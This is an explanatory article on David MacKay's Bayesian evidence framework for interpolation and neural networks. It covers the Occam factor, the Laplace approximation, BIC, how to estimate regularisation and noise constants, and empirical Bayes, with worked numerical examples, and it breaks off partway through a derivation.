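# Bayesian Interpolation and MacKay's Evidence Framework for Neural Networks

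## Fitting a curve to noisy data, and where MacKay's method came from

The evidence framework is a Bayesian method for fitting a flexible curve to noisy data, choosing how smooth the curve should be, and ranking different kinds of curve, all from the same data. The physicist David MacKay set it out in two 1992 papers, *Bayesian Interpolation* and *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*. Bayesian statistics treats a probability as a degree of plausibility and revises it as data arrive. The framework is named after the evidence, the probability a model assigns to the data before the data are observed, which is used to rank the models.

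### The noisy interpolation problem

Suppose an experimenter sets a dial to a series of positions x and records a value t at each one, with a small random error in every reading. The task is to estimate the curve that lies behind the readings, including the stretches between them. MacKay calls this interpolation. Statisticians usually call it regression, and neural network researchers call it learning.

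The dots alone do not determine which curve is right. A gently bending curve may miss every dot by a little, while a jagged one runs through all of them exactly. The jagged curve fits better, but it does so partly by fitting the random error, which is called overfitting. If the experimenter repeated the readings, the errors would be different, and the jagged curve would be wrong wherever it had followed the old ones.

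To turn the picture into mathematics, MacKay builds the curve by adding up simple ingredients called basis functions:

y(x) = w_1 φ_1(x) + w_2 φ_2(x) + … + w_k φ_k(x)

The φ's are fixed shapes, and the parameters w set how much of each shape goes into the curve. If the shapes are 1, x, x² and x³, the curve is a cubic polynomial. The shapes can also be identical bumps spaced along the x-axis, known as radial basis functions. The model is called "linear" because the parameters enter only as multipliers, though the curve itself can bend as much as the shapes allow.

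A feedforward neural network is the same kind of model, except that it learns the shapes as well as the multipliers. Each unit in the network's middle ("hidden") layer multiplies the input by a weight, adds an offset and passes the result through an S-shaped function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values plus another offset. A network with one input, one output and eight hidden units therefore has 25 parameters: eight input weights, eight hidden-unit offsets, eight output weights and the final offset. Learning the shapes makes the mathematics harder, so MacKay worked out the method for fixed shapes before he turned to networks.

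The usual measure of how badly a curve fits is the data error, half the sum of the squared gaps between curve and dots:

E_D = ½ Σ (y(x_m) − t_m)²

Minimising E_D alone is a poor way to choose the parameters when there are many of them. One of MacKay's test problems has 37 data points and a model of 60 bumps. With more multipliers than readings, a great many settings fit the points about equally well, and the ones with the lowest error swing wildly between the dots. The standard remedy is to add a penalty, the regulariser, that grows as the curve becomes less smooth or the parameters become larger. A common one is half the sum of the squared parameters, E_W = ½ Σ w². Neural network researchers call this weight decay. Instead of E_D, one then minimises

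M = αE_W + βE_D

where the regularising constant α sets the strength of the penalty and β sets the weight of the data.

The fit now depends on α. In the 60-bump example, MacKay drew the best curve at three values of α. At α = 6000 the curve was nearly flat and missed most of the pattern in the points. At a minute value of α it oscillated to fit the noise. At α = 2.5 it followed the trend of the points without fitting each one closely. When the data fit on one small graph, it is easy to see which curve is sensible. With dozens of inputs the curve can't be graphed, so a researcher needs another way to choose α.

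### How people chose before

Around 1990, researchers training neural networks had little theory to help them choose the number of hidden units, the weight decay rate and often several other settings, so they relied on rules of thumb. One was early stopping. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps that each lower the error, and early stopping halts this process before the error reaches its minimum. MacKay thought this amounted to patching a bad model. Another rule, the discrepancy principle, adjusts the smoothing until the squared misfit, in units of the noise variance, equals the number of data points.

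The more respectable approach was to hold some data back as a test set. The researcher fits each candidate to the remaining data, the training set, and keeps the one with the lowest error on the test set. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. The researcher divides it into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test.

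Test sets can detect overfitting. In a short conference paper, *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay plotted training error against test error for a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same problem. The networks that fitted the training data best were not the ones that did best on new data. MacKay objected, however, that points in the test set cannot help to fit the curve, and that a small test set gives a noisy estimate of performance. Trying ten values for each of three weight decay constants under ten-fold cross-validation also takes 10,000 training runs. MacKay wanted a method that used all the data both to fit the curve and to choose the settings, and that let the settings adjust themselves during training.

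### Regularisation as a prior

His starting point was an interpretation of M that was already well known in 1991. It rests on Bayes' rule, which for the parameters w of a model reads

posterior = likelihood × prior / evidence

The prior is the plausibility of each parameter setting before seeing the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data given that setting. The posterior is the plausibility of the setting after seeing the data. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by a constant that makes the total over all settings equal one.

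Assume that each reading equals the true curve plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance 1/β. The probability of a single reading is then proportional to exp(−½β(y − t)²). For independent readings the probabilities multiply, so the exponents add, and the likelihood of the whole data set is proportional to exp(−βE_D). Next assume, before any data, that each parameter comes from a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/α. By the same reasoning the prior is proportional to exp(−αE_W). Multiply the two:

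posterior ∝ exp(−αE_W − βE_D) = exp(−M)

The posterior is highest where M is lowest, so minimising squared error plus weight decay finds the most probable parameters under Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, even if the modeller never considered those assumptions.

For example, suppose the curve is a single unknown constant w, and three readings of it are 2, 3 and 4, with β = 1. Without a prior, the best estimate is the average, 3. With a prior, setting the slope of M to zero gives w = β(2 + 3 + 4)/(α + 3β), which is 2.99 at α = 0.01, 2.25 at α = 1 and 0.09 at α = 100. The prior pulls the estimate towards zero, more strongly as α increases. The variance of the estimate is one over the curvature of M at its minimum, which here is α + 3β, so at α = 1 the standard deviation is 0.5. With many parameters, the curvature becomes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, and its inverse gives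 the covariance matrix of the estimates.

Other penalties correspond to other priors. The cubic spline, for example, comes from penalizing the curve's squared second derivative, which amounts to a prior belief that the curve does not bend sharply. MacKay therefore treats two models with the same basis functions but different priors as different models, because they make different predictions about the data.

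Ordinary regularisation treats α and β as settings to be tuned. In this interpretation, α is one over the variance of the parameters and β is one over the variance of the noise, so both are unknown quantities that can be inferred with Bayes' rule.

### Three levels of inference

MacKay accordingly applies Bayes' rule three times. Writing D for the data and H for the model (its basis functions together with its type of regulariser and noise), the three applications are:

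1. Fitting the parameters, with α and β held fixed: P(w | D, α, β, H) = P(D | w, β, H) P(w | α, H) / P(D | α, β, H)
2. Setting α and β, with the model held fixed: P(α, β | D, H) = P(D | α, β, H) P(α, β | H) / P(D | H)
3. Comparing models: P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) P(H)

The denominator in each of the first two lines is the likelihood in the line below it. People who only want to fit parameters generally ignore P(D | α, β, H), because it is the same for every w and doesn't affect which w is best. MacKay's method depends on calculating it. As a function of α and β, it gives the relative plausibility of different amounts of smoothing. Averaged over α and β, it becomes P(D | H), the evidence for the model as a whole.

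Fitting the parameters this way often gives much the same answer as conventional statistics, as MacKay admits. At the levels above it, choosing whatever fits best fails, because lowering α or adding basis functions never makes the fit to the training data worse. MacKay's statement that conventional statistics had no general method for comparing models was a strong claim, since he himself cites Akaike's 1970 criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter to the data misfit, and describes cross-validation as the conventional "method of choice" for setting smoothing constants. He could fairly say, however, that these were separate methods, while his own procedure used one rule throughout.

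A good deal of scientific work lies outside all three levels. A diagram in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, a chapter of MacKay's later textbook (MacKay, 2003), divides data modelling into nine steps, including gathering data, creating models, deciding whether the existing models will do, and choosing future actions. Bayes' rule applies to only two of them, fitting each model and assigning preferences among the models. It can be used to compare a model of the planets built on epicycles with Copernicus's sun-centred model, but an astronomer who knew only the first could not have used it to invent the second. MacKay therefore writes the comparison of models as a proportionality, because the denominator would be a sum over every model under consideration, and someone may later think of a new one.

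Choosing an action is also a separate problem. It belongs to decision theory, which combines the probabilities with a loss function that specifies how bad each kind of mistake would be. Two people can agree on the probability of a flood and still make different decisions if a flood would harm one of them more. Preferring a model because it runs faster is a decision of this kind too. MacKay adds that even after ranking the models, one need not choose the top one, since the ideal Bayesian prediction averages over all the models, weighted by their probabilities.

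### Origins of the framework

The idea of comparing models by the probability they gave to the data is much older than its use on neural networks. MacKay traces it to the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, whose *Theory of Probability* (1939) used it on simple questions such as whether the data justified one additional parameter. According to MacKay, most later Bayesians concentrated instead on Jeffreys' work on stating prior knowledge carefully. Some economists and a few statisticians took up model comparison from the 1960s, and in 1982 Patrick and Wallace applied an equivalent method to rival theories about the geometry of megalithic stone circles.

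MacKay credits the framework, including the treatment of α and β, to Steve Gull and John Skilling, two researchers in image reconstruction. Reconstructing a sharp image from blurred and noisy measurements is an extreme form of interpolation. There may be more unknown pixels than measurements, so the result depends heavily on the regulariser and its strength. Gull and Skilling used a regulariser based on entropy, which favours the image with the least structure that the measurements permit, and they put their methods into a software package, MemSys5. Its manual, by Gull and Skilling (1999), describes Fortran subroutines for reconstructing images, power spectra and similar quantities. MacKay relies most on Gull's *Developments in Maximum Entropy Data Analysis* (1989), which appeared in the proceedings of a workshop at St John's College, Cambridge, in August 1988.

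MacKay had Gull as a supervisor when he was a Cambridge undergraduate, and his lecture text *Bayesian Inference* describes the problem that won him over to Bayesian methods. Unstable particles decay at random distances from a source, and a detector registers only the decays between 1 and 20 centimetres away. The task is to estimate the typical decay length from a list of observed distances. MacKay had found a formula that worked if the decay length was short compared with the window and could construct others for long ones, but he had none that worked in general. Gull wrote down the probability of the observations for a given decay length, allowing for the window, then used Bayes' rule to get the probability of the decay length given the observations. This expression covered every case. It also showed when the data were nearly uninformative. For example, an observed decay at 12 centimetres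 rules out very short decay lengths but barely limits how long the true one might be.

In 1988 MacKay moved to the California Institute of Technology for a doctorate under John Hopfield, a physicist known for his work on neural networks. He brought a method from Cambridge image reconstruction to neural network research, which lacked such a method. He defended his thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models*, on 10 December 1991. The journal *Neural Computation* received the two papers in May 1991 and published them one after the other in 1992. In *Bayesian Interpolation* MacKay presents himself mainly as a reviewer of Gull and Skilling's theory, which he demonstrates on curves for readers who worked on neural networks. The companion paper applies the theory to the networks themselves, where the basis functions are not fixed and several of the exact results become approximations.

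## The evidence for a model and the Occam factor

With α and β fixed for now and treated as part of the model H, the denominator in Bayes' rule for the parameters is

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) P(w | H) dw

and this is the evidence for the model. The integral runs over every setting of the parameters, multiplies the probability of the data under each setting by the prior plausibility of that setting, and adds up the results. The evidence is thus the average of the likelihood over the prior, whereas choosing a model by its best fit uses only the highest value of the likelihood. Statisticians also call it the marginal likelihood.

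The same number reappears when two models compete:

P(H_1 | D) / P(H_2 | D) = [P(D | H_1) / P(D | H_2)] × [P(H_1) / P(H_2)]

The posterior odds between two models equal their prior odds times the ratio of their evidences, which is called the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, offer a rough scale on which a ratio below 3 is barely worth mentioning, 3 to 20 is positive, 20 to 150 is strong, and anything higher is very strong. The right standard depends on the use, and they cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should be enough to convict only at odds of 1,000 to 1 or more. For measured quantities the evidence is a probability density, so its value depends on the units, and only ratios between models of the same data are meaningful.

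MacKay gives rival models equal prior probabilities and ranks them by evidence alone. He illustrates the limits of this approach with the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which he credits to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Under this hypothesis, the data had to come out exactly as they did, so its evidence is enormous. But every other possible data set has an equally specific hypothesis, and all of these hypotheses must share the prior probability, which leaves almost none for each.

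### A fixed budget of probability

Before the data arrive, a model assigns a probability to every possible data set, and these probabilities must add up to one. A flexible model can fit many different data sets, so it spreads the probability thinly, while a simple model concentrates it on a few. If both models can account for the observed data, the simple model will usually have given them the higher probability. If only the flexible model can, it will have given them the higher probability, because the simple model gave them almost none. MacKay illustrated this with a schematic drawing of two curves over a line of possible data sets, one tall and narrow and the other low and wide. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, later calculated actual curves for a toy problem.

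MacKay's textbook gives a numerical example using the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" fits it perfectly, but so does a rule that replaces each number x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, which would make the next number −19.9, so they can't be distinguished by fit alone. Suppose that under the general theory "add a whole number", the first term and the step could each be any whole number from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101 × 101 combinations produces the sequence, so the evidence is about 0.0001. For the cubic theory, let each of the three coefficients be a fraction with a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. Even after counting the different ways to write the same fraction, the evidence is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The data therefore favour the additive theory by about forty million to one, without any prior preference for simple rules.

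### The Occam factor for one parameter

Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations if both fit the facts. The evidence contains a term with a similar effect. Suppose a model has one parameter, and its prior is uniform over a range of width Δ. The prior density is then 1/Δ throughout the range, and the evidence is 1/Δ times the area under the likelihood curve. Write that area as the height of the curve's peak times an effective width δ, and

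evidence = best-fit likelihood × δ/Δ

The ratio δ/Δ is the Occam factor, and it is never greater than one. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (Knuth, Habeck and colleagues, 2014) defines δ as the area under the likelihood divided by the height of its peak, which makes the formula exact for a likelihood of any shape. For a Gaussian peak with standard deviation s, δ is √(2π) s, or about 2.5 s.

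Since δ is the width of the parameter range that is still plausible after seeing the data, the Occam factor is δ divided by the width of the prior range. MacKay suggests thinking of the model as a collection of submodels, only one of which remains plausible once the data arrive. With 40 submodels, the factor is 1/40. A parameter that must take a very precise value to fit the data has a small δ, so its penalty is large.

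MacKay also interprets the logarithm of the Occam factor as the information gained about the parameter. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) gives an exact version, in which the log evidence equals the log likelihood averaged over the posterior, minus the information gained in moving from the prior to the posterior. For a Gaussian peak, MacKay's interpretation is off by half a nat for each well-determined parameter, because the average log likelihood falls below its maximum by that amount.

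### Several parameters and the Hessian

With k parameters, the ratio of widths becomes a ratio of volumes. To calculate it, MacKay expands the logarithm of the posterior around its peak, w_MP. The slope there is zero, so the leading term is quadratic, and near the peak the posterior is proportional to

exp(−½ Δwᵀ A Δw)

where Δw is the distance from the peak and A is the Hessian of M. This is a Gaussian in k dimensions, and its integral is (2π)^(k/2) / √(det A). Multiplying by the height of the peak gives

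evidence ≈ P(D | w_MP, H) × P(w_MP | H) (2π)^(k/2) / √(det A)

The first term is the best-fit likelihood and the rest is the Occam factor. The determinant is the product of the curvatures along k perpendicular directions, so 1/√(det A) is the product of the posterior's widths in those directions. Replacing the peak by a Gaussian in this way is called the Laplace approximation. A researcher who has already computed the Hessian for the parameters' error bars needs little further calculation to get the evidence.

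For the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay, the Occam factor is α^(k/2) exp(−αE_W) / √(det A). In the earlier example of a constant fitted to the readings 2, 3 and 4, with α = β = 1, the Hessian is 4 and the most probable value is 2.25. The Occam factor is therefore ½ × exp(−2.53), or about 0.04. The ½ is the posterior's standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the prior's of 1. The exponential is an additional penalty because the most probable value is 2.25 standard deviations from the centre of the prior.

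Some parameters reduce a model's evidence more than others. MacKay's textbook shows a drawing of a tree with part of a box visible on each side of the trunk. The two parts match in height and colour, and there could be one box behind the tree or two. With 20 distinguishable heights and 16 colours, the evidence for two boxes is multiplied by 1/20 because the heights happen to match, by 1/16 because the colours do, and by about ½ for each box because one of its edges happens to be hidden. Together, these factors favour one box by roughly 1,000 to 1. The hidden edges reduce the evidence only slightly because the picture leaves their positions largely open, and a parameter that the data did not constrain at all would not reduce it.

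The Gaussian step is exact for MacKay's interpolation models with fixed basis functions, Gaussian noise and a quadratic regulariser, however many data points there are, because M is then exactly quadratic in w. For other models it is an approximation that improves with more data. Kass and Raftery's rule of thumb is that fewer than 5 data points per parameter is worrying and more than 20 is usually enough. The 25-parameter network that MacKay fitted to 37 points has fewer than 2 per parameter, though a Gaussian prior helps to keep the posterior close to Gaussian where the data constrain the parameters only weakly. If the posterior has several equivalent peaks, for instance because swapping two parameters leaves the fitted function unchanged, the estimate for one peak has to be multiplied by the number of peaks.

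### A worked example

Suppose we measure a quantity 25 times, each time with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the measurements average 0.8. Under model 0, the true value is exactly 0. Under model 1, it can be anything between −10 and 10, with every value equally plausible beforehand.

Model 1 fits best at 0.8, and there its likelihood exceeds that of model 0 by a factor of exp(25 × 0.8² / 2) = exp(8), or about 2,981. Model 0 has no free parameter and so no Occam factor. For model 1, the posterior standard deviation is 1/√25 = 0.2, the effective width is √(2π) × 0.2 = 0.501, and the Occam factor is 0.501/20, or about 0.025. The evidence therefore favours model 1 by 2,981 × 0.025, about 75 to 1. (The prior range ends 46 standard deviations away from the peak, so cutting the Gaussian off there makes no practical difference.)

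If the average had been 0.5, the best fit would have raised the likelihood by a factor of only exp(3.125), about 22.8. The Occam factor is the same, so the evidence ratio is 0.57, which favors model 0 by about 1.75 to 1. This preference is weak, but a conventional significance test would have rejected model 0, because 0.5 is 2.5 standard errors from zero. If the true value were zero, an average at least that far from zero would occur only about 1.2% of the time.

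The disagreement grows with the amount of data. With 2,500 measurements that average 0.05, the gap is still 2.5 standard errors and the significance test gives the same result, but the evidence now favours model 0 by about 17 to 1. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The significance test depends only on how surprising the data are if the true value is zero. The evidence also depends on how well model 1 predicted the data, and it predicted them badly because nearly all of its range lies much further from zero than 0.05.

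### Sensitivity to the width of the prior

The result depends on the chosen range of −10 to 10. The table shows the evidence ratio in favour of model 1 for other ranges centred on zero.

| Width of the prior range | Ratio when the average is 0.8 | Ratio when the average is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 629 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 0.057 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.0057 |

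From a width of 20 upwards, each tenfold widening of the range divides the ratio by ten. The data favour model 1 by 75 to 1 at a width of 20, but slightly favour model 0 at 2,000. The best value of the constant is still 0.8, with an error bar of 0.2, so the wider range makes no noticeable difference to someone who only wants to estimate it. A range of width 0.4 does not reach 0.8, and the ratio falls because model 1 can no longer fit the data well.

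Making the prior range infinite does not remove the dependence on it. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) notes that the effective width of the likelihood usually has a finite limit as the prior range grows, so the Occam factor goes to zero. A prior that is flat over the whole number line would therefore rule out model 1 whatever the data were. MacKay accepts this and insists in his textbook that model comparison needs proper priors, whose total probability is one.

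Critics conclude that the Bayes factor depends on the prior as well as the data. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) shows that, for fixed data, changing the prior scale can reverse which hypothesis the Bayes factor favours, and argues that no choice of scale avoids this. Two researchers with the same measurements will calculate the same significance level, but their Bayes factors may favour different hypotheses if their priors differ. Many applied statisticians choose vague priors because, with enough data, the posterior hardly depends on them. They don't intend the prior's width as a claim about the world, but it affects a model comparison as if it were one.

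MacKay replies that models with different priors are different models, so their evidences can be compared like any others. In the example, the evidence for the range of width 20 is 100 times the evidence for the range of width 2,000. That is reasonable, because the wider model put 99% of its probability on true values more than 10 away from zero, and the measurements came out at 0.8. MacKay therefore sees no need to find the one right prior in advance. He recommends trying several and ranking them by their evidence, as his method does with values of α.

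The Occam factor works best when the prior width represents a real expectation about the parameter. Fowlie takes Jeffreys' example of an object falling under gravity and compares a quadratic law for its height with a cubic one. With a broad prior of width 50 m/s³ on the cubic coefficient, four measurements favour the quadratic law by about 120 to 1. If the prior allows only tiny values of the coefficient, the evidence for the two laws is about equal, because they make nearly the same predictions. Which prior is right depends on what the cubic term represents. A researcher looking for a slow change in the strength of gravity should expect a tiny coefficient, while one watching a sheet of paper flutter to the ground should expect a large one.

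Halving or doubling the prior width changes the log evidence by 0.69 nats. At an average of 0.8, uncertainty of a factor of two either way gives evidence ratios between 37 and 149, which favour model 1 throughout. At an average of 0.5, the ratios run from 0.29 to 1.14, so neither model is clearly favoured, and even the most favourable range centred on zero gives model 1 only about 7 to 1. MacKay estimates that, for an unknown noise level, reasonable disagreement about the prior changes the log evidence by about 1, often much less than the differences between models. If every model in the comparison contains the same uncertain constant with the same prior, the effect of that prior largely cancels.

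His other defence is that any method of ranking models makes such assumptions implicitly, and that it is better to state them. Stating an assumption doesn't correct it, but comparing the evidence for different priors offers a way to do so.

### The evidence as a message length

Information theory gives another way to understand the Occam factor. An event of probability P can be encoded in −log₂ P bits, so a model that assigns the data a high probability also gives them a short code. The minimum description length principle, which Wallace and Boulton proposed in 1968, is to prefer the model that allows the shortest message from which a receiver could reconstruct the data exactly.

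The sender can transmit the best-fit parameters first and then the differences between the data and the fit. Adding parameters lengthens the first part of the message and shortens the second. The sender must also decide how precisely to state the parameters, since extra digits add bits but rounding too coarsely makes the differences larger. According to MacKay, the best precision is closely related to the posterior error bars, and the parameter part of the message is then almost exactly as long as the logarithm of the Occam factor implies.

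In the worked example, the range of width 20 contains about 40 distinguishable values of the constant (20/0.501 = 39.9), so specifying one takes 5.3 bits. Knowing that the constant is 0.8 shortens the rest of the message by 8/ln 2, or 11.5 bits. The net saving is 6.2 bits, which corresponds to the evidence ratio of about 75. If the range is 2,000 wide, specifying the value takes 12.0 bits, which is more than it saves. The prior width matters here too, because sender and receiver must agree beforehand on which values the message can specify.

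Rounding makes the two-part message slightly longer than necessary. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp showed how to avoid this. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a parameter value from the posterior, and the receiver can recover those bits after decoding the data. Since the string could have carried another message, its length is subtracted from the total. The net length is then exactly the negative log evidence, apart from a constant for the precision of the data. MacKay considers description length useful for teaching and for thinking about priors, but sees no advantage in it over calculating the evidence directly.

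### The Bayesian information criterion

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, derived a shortcut that needs neither a prior nor a Hessian. It selects the model with the largest value of

log(best-fit likelihood) − ½ k log n

where n is the number of observations. This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. It follows from the Laplace approximation because, as n grows, the posterior width of each parameter shrinks like 1/√n, and k such widths contribute −½ k log n to the log evidence. MIT's *The Bayes Information Criterion (BIC)* (2015), a set of course notes, shows which factors the shortcut leaves out, namely the prior density at the best fit, the powers of 2π and the part of each width that does not depend on n.

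In the example, BIC omits a factor of √(2π)/20, about 0.125. It therefore gives odds of 2,981/√25, or 596 to 1, in favour of model 1, eight times the correct 75 to 1. More data would not reduce this error, since the omitted factor does not depend on n. If the average were 0.5, BIC would favour model 1 by 4.6 to 1, while the evidence would favour model 0. Kass and Raftery nevertheless find BIC a reasonable guide in large samples, because the log evidence ratio usually grows with n, so a constant error in it matters less.

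BIC also has an implicit prior, so a researcher who uses it to avoid choosing a prior has in effect chosen one. Kass and Raftery report that BIC becomes accurate, under certain conditions, if the prior carries as much information as a single observation. Here that prior would be a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation 1. With it, the exact ratios are 430 at an average of 0.8 and 4.0 at 0.5, quite close to BIC's 596 and 4.6.

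Schwarz compared his criterion with Akaike's, which subtracts k instead of ½ k log n and so penalises parameters less once there are 8 or more observations. According to the MIT notes, if one of the candidate models is true, BIC selects the smallest true model with probability approaching one as the data accumulate. Akaike's criterion still accepts a single unnecessary parameter about 16% of the time, however large the data set. If none of the candidates is true, it is not clear which criterion is better.

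For flexible models, the main difficulty is the parameter count k. BIC would penalise the 60-bump model of 37 readings by ½ × 60 × log 37, about 108 nats. But 37 readings cannot determine 60 parameters, and the undetermined ones add almost no Occam penalty. In his conference paper, MacKay showed that, under certain assumptions about how the data constrain the parameters, the penalty in the log evidence scales as ½(γ log(N/γ) + γ), where N is the number of data points and γ, which replaces k, is the number of parameters that the data determine.

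## Choosing the smoothness and noise constants from the data

At the second level of inference, MacKay infers α and β from the data using P(D | α, β, H), the evidence for the two constants. This step also gives γ, the number that replaces k in the evidence's penalty. MacKay gives α and β a prior that is flat on a logarithmic scale, since someone who doesn't know a positive constant's value often doesn't know its order of magnitude either. The most probable values are then the ones with the highest evidence.

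### The evidence for α and β

When E_D and E_W are both quadratic, as with fixed basis functions and weight decay, the integral over the parameters has an exact answer:

log P(D | α, β, H) = −βE_D − αE_W + ½ Σ log[α / (λ_a + α)] + (N/2) log(β / 2π)

Here N is the number of data points, and E_D and E_W take their values at the most probable parameters. The sum runs over k perpendicular directions in parameter space. The curvature of M along each direction has two parts, λ_a from the data and α from the prior, so a large λ_a means that the data tightly constrain that combination of parameters. (The λ's are the eigenvalues of the data's part of the Hessian.)

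The first term is the misfit, which shrinks as α falls. The second penalizes parameters that are far from zero relative to the width of the prior. The sum is the part of the Occam factor that compares the posterior width in each direction, 1/√(λ_a + α), with the prior width, 1/√α. Its penalty is close to zero for a direction that the data hardly constrain and about ½ log(λ_a/α) for a direction with λ_a far above α, where it grows as α falls. The final term is larger for smaller noise. Without it, one could make the misfit term negligible by assuming enormous noise.

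The constant fitted to the readings 2, 3 and 4 has only one direction, with λ = 3β. At β = 1, the log evidence is −7.82 for α = 1 and −5.90 for α = 0.115. The readings are therefore about seven times as probable under the weaker prior, α = 0.115, because a constant near 3 is less surprising under it.

### The conditions at the maximum

MacKay, following Gull, finds the best α by setting the derivative of the log evidence to zero. Changing α also shifts the most probable parameters, but M = αE_W + βE_D is at its minimum there, so a small shift leaves M unchanged, and the first two terms contribute only −E_W. Each direction in the sum contributes ½[1/α − 1/(λ_a + α)], which equals λ_a/(λ_a + α) divided by 2α. The condition for the maximum is therefore

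2αE_W = γ, where γ = Σ λ_a / (λ_a + α)

The λ's are proportional to β, and the same steps for β lead to

2βE_D = N − γ

The quantity γ is the effective number of parameters. Each direction adds a number between 0 and 1 to γ, close to 1 if λ_a is much larger than α and close to 0 if λ_a is much smaller. This number is also the fraction of the unpenalised best fit that remains in that direction after the prior pulls the parameters towards zero.

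Rearranging the condition on α gives 1/α = Σw²/γ. Since 1/α is the variance of the prior, this is the usual variance estimate, a sum of squares divided by the number of samples, except that γ counts only the parameters that the data determine. The prior keeps the others near zero, so they add almost nothing to the sum.

The condition on β replaces two older rules for the squared misfit, 2βE_D. The discrepancy principle sets the fitted curve's misfit to N, which is the true curve's misfit on average. But a fitted curve always follows some of the noise, which lowers its misfit by about one unit for each parameter that the data determine. Least-squares fitting without a penalty allows for this by setting the misfit to N − k, which treats all k parameters as determined by the data. For the model with 60 bumps and 37 readings, this rule would require a misfit of −23. The evidence uses N − γ, which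 lies between the two and can't be negative.

If both constants are unknown, the readings 2, 3 and 4 give α = 0.115, β = 1 and γ = 0.96, with an estimate of 2.89 for the constant. The noise variance of 1 is the textbook unbiased estimate, the sum of the squared deviations from the average, 2, divided by N − 1. Maximum likelihood would divide by N and give 0.67. The discrepancy principle does worse here. With β known to be 1, it requires a misfit of 3, which gives an α of 0.71 and lowers the estimate to 2.42. According to MacKay, the misfit of the best curve is irrelevant to the choice of α and matters only for β.

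### Re-estimating the constants

The two conditions don't give α and β outright, because γ, E_W and E_D depend on them. MacKay solves them by repetition. One guesses α and β, finds the most probable parameters, calculates γ, and then sets

α = γ / 2E_W and β = (N − γ) / 2E_D

before fitting again. Suppose a model has four directions with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, and that at α = 1 the squared weights are those in the table.

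| λ | λ/(λ + 1) | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.49 | 5.0 |

The data determine the first two directions almost completely, half determine the third, and barely constrain the fourth. The next α is γ divided by 2E_W, the sum of the squared weights, which gives 2.49/5, or about 0.50. With this weaker penalty the weights grow, most of all in the last two directions. The sum of the squared weights rises to 5.73 and γ to 2.78, which gives α = 0.486. After another round or two α settles at 0.485. Using k = 4 in place of γ would have led to 0.76.

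Re-estimation needs only the trace of the inverse Hessian, because γ = k − α Trace(A⁻¹), while a direct search for the maximum would need the determinant of the Hessian at every trial value of α and β. Li, Mao and colleagues note that researchers had used re-estimation mainly as a heuristic, and show that under a Gaussian assumption it is closely related to the EM algorithm, a standard method that alternates between averaging over the unknown parameters and maximising over the constants. EM sets α to k divided by the posterior average of Σw², whereas re-estimation sets it to γ divided by Σw² at the peak. In the example, EM moves more slowly, taking α from 1 to 0.61 in its first step, but it ends at the same value.

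The width of the peak in the evidence shows how well the data determine the constants. MacKay estimates the standard deviation of log α as √(2/γ) and that of log β as √(2/(N − γ)). In the four-direction example γ ends at 2.79, so α is uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 either way. To get the evidence for the model as a whole, he multiplies the height of the peak by these widths and by the prior density of the constants, which together act as an Occam factor for α and β.

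### The demonstration on data set X

MacKay tried the method on data set X, the 37 points used in the 60-bump example. The curve that generated them has abrupt changes of slope. With β fixed at its true value, the evidence peaked at α = 2.5. This value had given the sensible curve in the earlier example, between the oversmoothed one at α = 6000 and the oscillating one. The one-sigma interval ran from 1.3 to 5.0, about a factor of two either way.

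He then compared this with the usual method by finding the α with the lowest error on each of two test sets, both more than twice the size of X. The evidence maximum lay between the two minima, but the gap between those minima on a log scale was wider than the evidence interval. So test error located the best α less precisely with 90 additional data points than the evidence did with none.

Wolpert, in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, argued that the same graph was too easy a test, because the test error hardly changes as α varies over three orders of magnitude around 2.5, so almost any α in that range would have done as well. Because the curve is so flat, a little noise can also shift its minimum a long way. The evidence picked out a value of α more precisely, but on this problem the precision made little difference to the predictions.

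A problem for which the best α can be calculated allows a more demanding test. Marion and Saad, in *Hyperparameters, Evidence and Generalisation for an Unrealisable Rule*, studied a linear model that learns from examples of a rule, and varied how far the rule departed from linearity. When the rule was linear, the constants with the highest evidence also gave the lowest average error on new inputs. When it was nonlinear, the model could not reproduce it with any setting, and the constants with the highest evidence no longer gave the lowest error. Even with fairly large departures from linearity, though, the error was only a few percent above the lowest attainable.

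### Choosing a prior after seeing the data

Choosing α from the data means choosing the prior from the data, then using the same data again to fit the parameters. MacKay admits that this bothered him when he first heard the method explained. Bayesians call the practice empirical Bayes and have long complained about it. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, report that the statistician Dennis Lindley used to say that only an empirical Bayesian was worse than a frequentist. Their main practical objection is that fixing a constant at its best value ignores the uncertainty about it, so the intervals for the parameters are too narrow.

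MacKay answers that the model's real prior is not the Gaussian with the chosen α. It is the average of the Gaussians for every α, weighted by the prior on α, and the researcher can write this average down before seeing any data. Applying Bayes' rule to it gives

P(w | D, H) = ∫ P(w | D, α, H) P(α | D, H) dα

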